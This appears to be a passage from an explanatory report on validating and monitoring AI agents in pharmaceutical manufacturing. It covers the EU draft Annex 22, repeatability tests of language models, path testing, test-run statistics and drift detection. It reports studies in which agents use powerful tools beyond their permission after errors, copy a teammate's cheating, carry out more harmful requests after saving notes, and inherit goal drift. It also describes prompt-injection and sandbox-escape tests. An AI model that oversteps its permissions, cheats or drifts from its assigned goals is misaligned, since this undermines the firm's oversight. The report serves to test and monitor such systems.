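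FDA has moved closer to the approach ISPE wants. According to Drapeau, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance uses a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use. A lawyer quoted by BioSpace says FDA also expects firms to validate AI software for specific GMP uses.

In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles, listed in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach and life cycle management, and none of the ten headings excludes any type of model. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* explains that the principles extend to production but are not binding. They support a graduated approach in general terms but do not specify what evidence an agent would need.

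### The June 2026 workshop and the state of the annex

The drafters received about 1,300 comments, and EMA began to reconsider. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes the aim as a risk-based approach to generative AI, with guardrails as a possible safeguard. Guardrails are controls around a model, such as a gate that blocks prohibited actions.

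EMA put questions to the experts under six topics:

- How could the annex accommodate models that adapt or whose output varies, and how would firms validate them?
- How reliably can guardrails prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when they fail?
- How much human oversight does a firm still need once guardrails are in place?
- What evidence would justify relying on a guardrail, and how does it stay effective when the model changes?
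- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough?
- How can a firm audit suppliers and keep track of changes when the guardrails run in someone else's cloud?

Most of the blocks in Rosenthal's distillation experiment came from a badly placed limit, so a count of blocked actions is poor evidence that a guardrail works. A firm would have to show how many dangerous proposals the guardrail let through and how many harmless ones it stopped.

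EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from industry associations as leads on all six topics. Discussion on the open day may therefore have leaned towards finding ways to permit the technology. The agenda gives the most time, 75 minutes, to validation and life cycle management.

EMA published the workshop report on 2 October 2026. According to Suzuki, the drafting group has since discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based strategy. The discussion is a clear shift from the 2025 text but not a decision, and it leaves open which uses the group would allow and what evidence it would require.

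Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA said in February that it expected a final document by the end of the year. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' work plan sets a fourth-quarter target for giving the European Commission a final text, so publication and entry into force could come later even if the inspectors meet it. A firm planning in December 2026 should check for a final text. Until one appears, the firm has only the 2025 draft and its exclusion to work from.

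### Language models that repeat themselves exactly

Suzuki tested how well language models meet the draft's condition that identical inputs give identical outputs. In each request, a model received a requirement and a set of public documents about a medical device, and had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", with a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two services, which made 14 deployments. Each deployment received the same 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days.

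Suzuki asked for the most repeatable settings each service would accept, but all 14 deployments gave varying output for at least one request, and 12 changed at least one answer. One question was whether a study met the requirement to use at least two blood glucose meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level with each. On a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

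The passages cited as evidence changed even more often than the answers. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed an answer within a day, but it changed its answer between the two days on one or two requests, depending on the service, so a one-day test would have missed these changes.

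The way servers do arithmetic is one known cause of such variation. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping can change that order. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model selects, and everything after that word may differ.

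Suzuki then ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single dedicated processor, using software that keeps the arithmetic the same however requests are grouped. All 700 outputs over two days were identical, character for character. With the software switched off and eight senders using the server at once, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the answer varied on five. The software lengthened the run by 18%.

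A complete pipeline, from reading scanned pages to checking quotations, also reproduced every intermediate result for 776 assessments. The results stayed the same after interruptions and restarts, with documents in a different order, and on another machine with the same type of processor. Suzuki's employer sells the pipeline.

A language model can therefore be both static and deterministic. The draft excludes language models by name and presents this as following from its exclusion of models that change or whose output varies. That reasoning does not hold for a language model served in this way, although the exclusion by name would still apply.

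Repeatability is useful in GMP work. If a firm changes a prompt and an assessment comes out differently, it knows that the prompt caused the difference. An auditor can also regenerate an old assessment and compare it with the stored one. Repeating an agent's work also requires saving what each tool returned, because the same search may find a new deviation next month and change what the agent does next.

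But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and repeating a test can fail to show that the answer was a close call. When Suzuki moved the pipeline to another type of processor, 650 assessments still had exactly the same prompts, but the answer changed on 30 of them (nearly 5%). The processors' rounding differences have no bearing on whether a device meets a requirement, so these 30 answers were probably close calls. A tester who repeated those assessments on the original machine would have got the same answers every time.

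A case in Pharmaceutical Online shows the more serious risk. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a European drug firm whose AI tool proposed severities for deviations. At one packaging site, the tool rated every deviation low or medium, although some should have been high. It had been trained on data from a plant that makes sterile products, and it gave these lower ratings when it did not find familiar words such as "sterile".

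Running each report through the tool twice would not have revealed this, even if it had returned the same rating every time. Testing each site as a separate subgroup, which the draft recommends where applicable, probably would have. Exact repetition doesn't show whether the evidence covers the cases the system will meet, which is the main question. Coverage is easier to show for the camera, which receives one kind of image, than for an agent, which receives whatever operators write and whatever its tools return.

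### Testing the path as well as the answer

Burugupalli and colleagues propose testing an agent's whole process, from the first plan through searches, tool calls and hand-offs to the moment a person steps in, because a plausible answer can hide a mistake in how the agent reached it. For example, an agent might correctly blame a worn part for the heavy tablets without having opened any record of that press. A test that checked only the answer would count this guess as a success.

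The VITAL framework divides an agent's behaviour into five domains and uses a risk score to determine how much testing the agent needs. The examples here apply the five domains to the heavy tablets.

| Domain | What the tester checks | A fault that a correct answer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | The agent breaks the task into sensible steps in a sensible order | It settles on a cause before it reads any records |
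| Tool use and execution | It makes only authorised calls and does not try to gain more access | It tries an administrator's tool after a server error |
| Retrieval | It uses and cites approved sources and ignores commands hidden in them | It cites the maintenance log of a different press |
| Coordination | Agents pass complete information to each other, and the receiver can verify the sender | A search agent's list loses the latest deviation |
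| Human–agent interaction | A person can see, question and stop what the agent is doing | The reviewer's screen does not show that a search failed |

Testers give the agent ordinary cases and cases with missing data, conflicting records or deliberate attacks. They run each case several times, compare the results with past decisions, and ask experts to judge the agent's steps where no right answer exists. For AstraZeneca's system that analyses disease data, the proposed tests include repeating its calculations, inserting malicious commands into its input and trying to break out of its restricted environment.

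This replaces the expected output of an ordinary script with rules that every acceptable path must satisfy. For the deviation agent, one rule might require it to open the record of the right press before naming a cause, and another might forbid it to open a CAPA until a person has confirmed the root cause. Software can check such rules against the log of tool calls, whatever order of steps the agent chose.

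Judging the agent's plans is less certain, because a written plan is model output, like the explanations Drapeau distrusts, and may not reflect what determined the next action. If the plan and the tool calls disagree, a tester should rely on the calls.

The results go into an evidence package with ten categories:

- The purpose of the system and the people accountable for it: a context-of-use specification and a governance model.
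- What the system consists of: specifications for its data and its design, and a register of outside suppliers and models.
- How the firm tested it: a protocol with acceptance criteria and the results.
- How others can follow what it did: specifications for logging and for making its behaviour open to review.
- How the firm will watch it after launch: a monitoring plan.

The package is close to what EMA and FDA call for in their joint principles, including "detailed, traceable, and verifiable" documentation. It also covers matters that existing texts mostly leave open. Burugupalli and colleagues compared seven groups of regulations and standards and found good coverage of intended use, data integrity and change control, but much less on tool permissions, hand-offs between agents and how to reconstruct an agent's path.

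The five domains came out of a review of 113 sources, including regulations, preprints, industry documents and journal articles. Few of these deal directly with agents in clinical development, so many come from neighbouring fields. The 18 specialists, interviewed for 30 to 45 minutes each, agreed that checking outputs alone is not enough. Technical staff put more weight on permissions and logging, while clinical and governance staff put more on accountability and on the evidence they would need before signing.

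This reasonably supports the choice of domains but gives weaker support for using them in a plant, because none of the interviewees has a listed role in manufacturing or quality control.

No one has yet measured how many faults path testing finds that output testing misses. Burugupalli and colleagues describe faults that a plausible answer could hide in their four clinical applications, but give no counts. Their planned study would measure the share of known faults that testers detect and how long a validation decision takes compared with ordinary practice. They also suggest changing a model, a permission or a data source without telling assessors whether the change should affect the risk. If the framework worked well, it would require more testing only after the changes that should affect the risk.

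### How many clean runs a firm needs

Suppose an agent breaks one of its path rules with probability *p* in each run, and that runs are independent. As with sampled tablets, the chance of *n* runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 runs without a violation, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a 300-run test would finish without a violation at most one time in twenty.

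| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time to collect that many deviations at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 9 days |
| 1% | 299 | About 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 15 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 12½ years |

At 200 deviations a month, a violation rate of 1% would mean two violations a month, and 0.01% would mean about one every four years. No single plant can demonstrate the lower rate with real cases before launch. Test runs are inexpensive, and Suzuki's commercial tests cost about $1,291 for at least 9,800 requests. But if an expert needs ten minutes to judge each result, judging 30,000 results takes 5,000 hours.

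A single violation raises the number of runs needed. With one violation in 300 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1.6%, and the firm would need roughly 475 runs with no more than one violation to bring it below 1%. If the firm changes the prompt to fix the fault, it has a new agent and the count starts again.

Repeating the test until the agent passes does not show that it will keep to its limits either. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If the firm makes ten trivial changes to the prompt and runs a new 300-run test after each, the chance that the agent passes at least one test is about 40%. The draft annex requires firms to record how many times they have used their test data, which helps inspectors notice repeated testing.

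### Where the 3/n rule misleads

The formula applies only if the runs are independent. If a firm tests 30 deviations ten times each, it has 300 runs, but the agent's success may depend almost entirely on which deviation it is given. If so, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, which is only enough to rule out a violation rate above about 10%. Suzuki acknowledges a similar limitation, since the 70 requests came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement.

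Runs can also influence one another. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated were far more likely to cheat. If a deviation agent learns from earlier cases in the same way, violations will come in clusters. A test in which every run starts with an empty record would miss the clusters.

Test cases must also resemble the cases that matter most. If 2% of a plant's deviations are critical, 300 typical deviations include about six critical ones. If the agent handles all six correctly, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on critical deviations. The plant would need more than six years of deviations to collect 300 critical ones. Staff can write artificial critical cases, as long as they treat the result as evidence about artificial cases.

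A test environment that is too reliable creates a similar problem. In the experiments by Parkinson and colleagues, agents used powerful tools after ordinary ones had briefly failed. A firm whose test servers never return an error would not see that behaviour until the agent was in use.

Graders may also miss some violations. If they catch only 80% of them, 300 apparently clean runs rule out only violation rates above 1.25%, rather than above 1%. Software can catch nearly all missing approvals, but graders may catch fewer than 80% of wrong root causes.

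The firm has to use the same agent it tested. Some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers changed between days even though its version name stayed the same. A new model, prompt, tool or data source can also make the earlier test runs irrelevant, so monitoring has to continue after launch.

### Testing the gate separately from the agent

A firm needs far fewer runs to test limits that ordinary software enforces. Suppose the triage agent's account must be blocked from performing 12 types of action on five types of record. Using an ordinary test script, a tester tries all 60 combinations and expects "access denied" each time. The result does not depend on why the agent tried the action, so the tester does not need to anticipate every situation that could lead to the attempt. The firm has to repeat the 60 attempts whenever someone changes the permissions.

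Wrong judgments within the agent's permissions are harder to rule out beforehand. A firm might hope to combine two modest results. If the agent proposes a wrong severity in fewer than 1% of cases, and an independent check misses fewer than 1% of those errors, fewer than one case in 10,000 ends with a wrong severity. Showing this would take 600 trials instead of 30,000. If the agent and the check each completed 300 trials without error, the firm could have about 90% confidence that both limits hold.

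The 300 wrong severities needed to test the check are hard to find. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of cases would have to handle about 30,000 cases to produce that many, and mistakes invented by staff are an imperfect substitute. Before launch, a firm can show fairly convincingly that an agent cannot close a deviation or release a batch. It can realistically show an error rate of around 1% for the severities the agent proposes, and only for the kinds of deviation it has tested.

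## Drift, and how to detect it

The evidence a firm collects before launch covers one version of an agent doing one job in the plant as it was then. Drift is a change over time in inputs, process, system or use that makes this evidence no longer apply. Drift can happen even if the agent stays the same. If a tablet plant also starts filling syringes, 300 clean runs on tablet deviations are little help in predicting how the agent will handle a contaminated syringe.

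| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The process | A new supplier's powder dries faster, so the dryer's model predicts the wrong moisture |
| The inputs | A new packaging line sends the triage agent reports about labels and cartons, which its test cases did not include |
| The relation between input and outcome | Operators report a rattling press as before, but since a redesign the rattle means a cracked part and not a loose cover |
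| The model | The supplier updates the hosted model without changing its name |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent saves notes on past cases and, after a few hundred, copies old severities where it used to check the records |
| The use | Staff start pasting the agent's triage summary into the investigation report as the root cause |

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a paper on medical AI, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between input and outcome. The two often occur together. For example, a new powder can change the drying, the deviations that operators report, and what those reports mean.

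One wrong severity rating is not drift. If the firm accepted the agent on evidence that a few percent of its ratings would be wrong, occasional errors are expected, although someone still has to correct them.

An approved change is not drift either, because change control requires the firm to assess its effect beforehand and update the evidence. But a change approved for one purpose can cause drift elsewhere. For example, purchasing and quality staff may test the new powder thoroughly in tablets without checking whether the dryer's model or the triage agent still works with it.

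### A control chart for disagreements

Suppose an agent proposes severities for 200 deviations a week across several plants, and reviewers normally disagree with 4% of them, or eight a week. The number varies by chance, so the firm needs a rule for which weeks are unusual. A control chart plots the weekly rate between two limits, each three standard deviations from the normal rate. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula for proportions:

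limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 200, the upper limit is 8.2%, so it takes at least 17 disagreements in a week to trigger an alarm. If the true rate stays at 4%, an alarm occurs in about 0.3% of weeks, or once in a little over six years.

If a model update raises the rate to 6%, reviewers disagree with 12 ratings in an average week, still well below 17. The chance of an alarm is 9.5% each week, so the average delay is 1/0.095, or 10.6 weeks. At four extra disagreements a week, the agent makes about 42 extra errors before the alarm. The chance that 20 weeks pass without an alarm is 14%.

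Reviewers catch those 42 errors, but they miss others. If they catch 80% of wrong severities, the agent's true error rate has risen from 5% to 7.5%, and unnoticed errors have risen from two a week to three, which adds about 11 over the 10.6 weeks.

### What CUSUM gains

The control chart treats each week separately, so five slightly bad weeks in a row count for no more than one. A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds the evidence up. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes:

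C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

W_t = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if the reviewer agrees, or ln(p₁/p₀) if the reviewer disagrees

Here p₀ is the normal rate of disagreement and p₁ is the lowest rate the firm considers unacceptable. With p₀ at 4% and p₁ at 6%, each agreement subtracts 0.021 from the score and each disagreement adds 0.405. A week with eight disagreements lowers the score by 0.80, and a week with twelve raises it by 0.91. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a year with few disagreements cannot hide a later problem.

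The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, explains the trade-off: a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A threshold of 5.5 gives a false alarm about once every 340 weeks, close to the control chart's 330, so the two are fair to compare. These are the average delays, if the CUSUM starts at zero and staff update it after every deviation:

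| True disagreement rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 6% | 10.6 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 8% | 2.3 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| 12% | 1.1 weeks | 0.9 weeks |

At 6%, CUSUM roughly halves the number of extra errors, to about 20 that reviewers catch and about five that they miss. It has almost no advantage for large jumps, and a control chart is easier to explain to an inspector.

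Both calculations assume that deviations are independent. If one faulty press produces ten similar reports and the agent misjudges all of them, a single misunderstanding can look like drift. The firm can count such a group as one case.

### Many measurements at once

A dryer has dozens of sensors, and a chart for each would miss unusual combinations. Hotelling's T² condenses all the readings into one number:

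T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of current readings, m is the list of their normal averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each reading varies and how closely the readings move together.

Suppose the temperatures of the exhaust air and the granulate normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Today the air is two standard deviations above normal and the granulate is two below. Neither reading breaches its own three-sigma limit, but T² is 80, well above the limit of 11.8 that would give about the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart. If both temperatures were two standard deviations above normal, T² would be only 4.2.

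With 40 sensors, many of which nearly duplicate each other, S⁻¹ becomes unreliable. Engineers therefore reduce the readings to a few shared patterns, called principal components, and calculate T² from those. They also calculate the residual distance, which measures what the patterns leave out:

Q = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reading predicted from the patterns alone, with every reading scaled to its standard deviation. For the two temperatures, a single pattern, in which both rise together, accounts for 95% of the variation. Today's readings do not follow this pattern at all, so its T² is zero, but Q is 8, compared with a normal average of 0.1. T² is therefore good at detecting that the whole dryer is running hot, while Q is good at detecting a failing sensor or a blocked filter.

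Neither method can detect a change that leaves every sensor reading normal, such as an impurity in the new powder. They also can't assess the agent's judgment, although a firm could apply them to data from the agent's logs, such as the number of searches, records opened and retries per case.

### Comparing inputs with the test cases

A firm can also check whether the agent still receives the kinds of input it was tested on. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two measures as standard in commercial monitoring of language models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is for continuous quantities such as moisture:

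D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of old and new values that are at most x. If 30% of earlier batches started with at most 20% moisture and 50% of recent ones did, D is at least 0.20. With 200 batches in each group, a D above about 0.136 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The Population Stability Index is for categories:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the new and old shares of category i. Suppose the test cases were 70% tablet deviations, 20% packaging and 10% sterile products, and this month's cases are 55%, 20% and 25%. The PSI is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate shift and higher values a large one.

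This comparison would probably have helped the drug firm in Bhandari's case, whose severity tool was trained on data from a sterile plant and then underrated deviations at a packaging site. The comparison needs no reviewers or correct answers, so it can raise an alarm on the first day of use.

An alarm does not necessarily mean the agent is performing worse. With 100,000 sensor readings in each group, a D of just 0.006 is statistically significant, but a difference that small rarely matters. Both measures can also miss a real change. If the description of a press's rattle stays the same but the rattle comes to mean something different, the inputs look the same and neither measure responds.

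Most of the published evidence on detecting drift in drug processes comes from demonstrations. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record for monitoring industrial models and apply it to software that predicts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. The record defines the conditions in which the model should work and includes a measure of how far new data depart from the training data. They found that most of the effort went into organising the data and test scenarios, after which software could generate the record automatically. They did not measure how quickly the method detects drift or how often it raises false alarms, which a plant would need to know.

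### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

A fixed set of cases is the best way to detect a supplier's update. If a firm gives the agent the same cases every week, any change in the answers beyond normal variation must come from the system.

To detect drift, the firm first has to measure how much an unchanged model's answers vary. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 of 70 repeated requests, so a few changed severity ratings don't prove drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two runs of the same unchanged model. A later change suggests drift only if it is larger than the difference between those runs. Asking a question in six wordings adds little independent evidence, so Kaplan counts 180 prompts as 30 questions.

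Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper check. They send a model the single letter "x", request one token (a word or part of a word), and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. To compare two groups of responses, they calculate

S = (1/k) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

where ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each group, and k is the number of tokens. They then pool the responses, split them at random many times and calculate S for each split. If hardly any random split gives an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

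At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test. On deliberately altered copies of five open models, the check told altered from unaltered models slightly better than the algebra test did, scoring 0.915 against 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The researchers monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only very large shifts, so the true number could be higher.

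A firm that relies on a hosted model can expect an unannounced change about once a year, though the rate varies widely between providers. The check for such changes requires the model's output probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable hosted models on one large marketplace return.

The check also compares each day with the day before, which works for a sudden update but can miss a slow change. To catch slow changes, the firm needs a fixed reference from the time of validation. An alarm shows only that something changed, so the firm still has to rerun full cases to find out whether severities are affected.

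A model's behavior can change while its version name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's answers in June and August under the same name. One component of its bias had halved and another was unchanged, so a single summary score could have missed the change. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, and later in all runs under the closest setting still available.

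*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but a single failure could just as easily be ordinary variation.

Announced upgrades need the same tests. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between successive releases of open chat models and found that scores on trust benchmarks changed by 8 percentage points on average, with 47.5% of the changes for the worse. A newer model may be worse at the firm's task even though newer models are usually more capable.

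### How reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan's main experiment shows that a fixed set can also miss a real change. It trained copies of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, and the share that was subtly harmful ranged from none to all. As that share grew, Llama gave steadily worse answers to unrelated test questions, for example by seeking more resources than a task needed.

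Qwen, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew, as the copies of Llama had. Averaging the score over all the questions would also have hidden the change, because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

This result came from small, deliberately altered models, so it does not show how often a supplier's update causes hidden changes. But suppliers and firms shorten reasoning to save money. A firm should record the reasoning setting with every test, run some cases with reasoning off, and treat a different setting as a new version of the agent.

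### Agents that change as they work

An agent can drift even if its model never changes, because its behaviour also depends on what it has saved or read. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents complete harmless web and household tasks and save notes on how they had done them. They then gave the agents harmful requests along with the three most relevant notes.

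All seven models carried out more of the harmful requests than before on all three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When agents kept adding notes as they worked, the rate rose early and did not come back down.

In this continuing version of the experiment, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with notes, but 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, so longer input was not the cause. They attribute the difference to the notes describing how to finish a task but never when to stop. Adding notes about refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

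A triage agent that saves its completed cases could develop a similar bias, because most deviations are routine and most of its notes would describe cases it did not escalate. The experiment did not test this, but a firm can check for it by running the fixed cases with the agent's current memory as well as with an empty one. An agent could also drift through the tools it accumulates. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that write new tools or adopt them from online repositories, then reuse them in similar tasks. A GMP system can block agents from adding tools.

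Long tasks are another possible cause of drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a stock-trading simulation, such as maximising profit, then showed them news and emails that favoured another goal. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment over 30 trading periods, and every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. A firm that replaces a poor model halfway through an investigation should therefore restart the case without giving the new model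 the old record of work.

Menon and colleagues also tested a queue of emergency patients, which is closer to deviation triage. They measured drift as

drift = pairs in the wrong order / pairs that could be in the wrong order

In the takeover test, only Qwen3-235B still departed noticeably from its orders. The agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first, so the result may partly reflect which goal the models prefer. Each experiment also had only five runs. Still, the measure would work well for a deviation queue. If two critical deviations should come before three minor ones, there are six pairs of one critical and one minor deviation. When one critical deviation is first in the queue and the other is last, three of those pairs are in the wrong order, and the score is 0.5.

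*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. But Rath simulated how agents might behave rather than running actual agents, so the figures are not evidence of how often drift occurs.

Rath's proposed index is also a single score, so a large change in one measure can go undetected. It averages 12 measures and raises an alarm when the result falls below 0.75. If an agent completely changed its choice of tools, its score would drop by only about 0.08, from a typical starting value of 0.94 to 0.86. A triage agent could therefore switch from the plant's maintenance log to an outdated copy without setting off the alarm.

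### Which method detects which drift

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart or CUSUM on disagreements | Any drift that makes reviewers disagree more often | Errors that reviewers miss |
| T² and residual distance | Changes in the process or its sensors | Anything the plant does not measure |
| Input comparison | New products, lines or wording | A new meaning for familiar inputs; a model update |
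| Fixed test cases | Changes to the model, prompt or settings | Changes in the plant; effects of memory if the test starts without it |
| Log of users, tools and record types | Use by new departments or for new kinds of record | Heavier reliance on the same output |

The log is the simplest of these. A database query can list who used the triage agent last month and on which records, and compare the list with the intended use. The query won't show whether investigators have begun pasting the agent's summary in as the root cause. Checking for that means comparing finished investigations with the agent's drafts, which software can do by looking for copied text.

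### When the right answer comes late or never

Reviewers' opinions are only a proxy for how serious a deviation really was. The firm may learn that a deviation was not minor only when the same part fails again or a stability test, which checks stored samples over time, gives a bad result. If that takes three months, a CUSUM that needs five weeks of results will signal after 18 weeks, by which time the agent will have rated about 3,600 deviations. For many deviations rated minor, the firm never learns whether the rating was right.

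One option is to monitor the agent's own output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies CUSUM to how often a radiology AI reports a finding, after adjusting for factors such as the patient's age. The method is designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding. It doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses, but so far it has been tested only in a simulated feasibility study. If the triage agent normally rates 20% of deviations as major or critical, halving the odds would lower this to 11%.

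Such a fall could also mean that the plant performed better that month, so the firm should adjust for product and production line. And if the agent wrongly raises five severity ratings and wrongly lowers five others, the overall rate does not change.

A more reliable option is to have an expert rate a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers. Detection is slow unless many cases are rated each week. The CUSUM in the example needs about 1,020 cases to detect a rise from 4% to 6%, which takes almost a year at 20 blind ratings a week and about ten weeks at 100.

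### Reviewers who stop disagreeing

The disagreement rate also depends on how carefully reviewers check. Suppose the agent's true error rate rises from 5% to 7.5% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 53%. Reviewers still disagree with 4% of the ratings, so neither chart shows a change, even though unnoticed errors have risen from two a week to seven.

If disagreements do become rarer, the control chart still won't signal it, because its lower limit is slightly below zero and even a week with no disagreements counts as normal. A second CUSUM, set to detect a fall from 4% to 2%, would signal the change. The firm then has to find out whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking its work.

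It can be hard to tell why staff correct an AI less often. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* used control charts to monitor an AI that outlines organs for radiotherapy. Staff corrected the outlines less in routine use than during the initial tests, which could mean they had come to trust the AI too much. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers thought it more likely that staff had taken extra care during the tests.

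### When the monitor itself drifts

Many firms will use a second language model to grade the agent's answers, and a supplier can update that model too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate self-adapting agents. In May 2026, the effect under study had an average strength of 1.18. In June, the same protocol and model version name gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The study attributes this to a silent model update, though a software fault could also produce eight identical zeros. Either way, a firm relying on this evaluator would have drawn the opposite conclusion a month later.

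Kaplan argues that a grader need not be perfect, because its biases largely cancel out when it grades the agent before and after a change. But this holds only if the grader stays the same. A simple check is to keep a set of old answers with their grades and have the grader mark them again every week. Since the answers are fixed, any change in the grades means the grader has changed.

A gate needs a similar test, because its simulation may no longer match the dryer, a sensor may read too low, or an administrator may loosen a permission. The firm can regularly send the gate proposals that it should block and others that it should allow, and compare the gate's predictions with later measurements. The firm should also repeat the tests of prohibited actions on a schedule, not only when someone reports a permission change, because unreported changes are the most likely to cause trouble.

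### After an alarm

The firm has to plan its response before an alarm occurs, because it may need to stop the agent the same day. Not every alarm justifies stopping the agent, and some will be false. Ten independent charts that each give a false alarm every 330 weeks on average will together give one about every 33 weeks. A shift in the inputs might only call for a closer look within a day or two, but the firm should suspend the agent at once after a CUSUM alarm on disagreements or a prohibited action that got past the gate.

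**The firm can fall back to a manual process.** For a dryer, this can mean returning to the approved set point and the ordinary controller. For triage, people have to do the work. At 40 minutes each, 200 deviations a week take 133 hours, which is more than three full-time employees can do. If the firm has cut those positions, it has no fallback and will be under pressure to dismiss the alarm. It could have people triage one deviation in ten from start to finish, which keeps them in practice and provides ratings that the agent has not influenced. An older version of the agent is a good fallback only if the new version caused the problem. If the cause is a new powder, the older version would be just as unprepared for it.

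**The firm should find out what the drift has already affected.** This look-back has to start when the drift began, which is before the alarm. The last time the CUSUM was at zero is a rough estimate of when that was. Suppose the alarm comes in week 30, the CUSUM was last at zero in week 24, and the agent last passed its fixed test cases in week 20. If the model is the cause, a cautious firm would go back to week 20 and recheck about 2,000 deviations, which takes 333 hours at ten minutes each. If the new powder is the cause, the look-back should start with the first batch that contained it, because the fixed cases could not have detected the change.

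Staff should begin with deviations rated minor, since they may never have been investigated, and with batches that have not yet left the plant. They should then move on to batches already on the market, which US rules on unexplained discrepancies also cover. A random sample can show how widespread the problem is, but it cannot clear a particular batch. Staff should record corrected severities beside the original ones, so readers can still see what the person who released the batch knew at the time.

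Firms should revalidate an agent before restarting it. According to Niazi, regulators expect a firm to define in advance what triggers revalidation. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* explains that the EU's draft Annex 22 makes retesting the default after any change to the model, its inputs or its surroundings, and that a firm must justify testing less.

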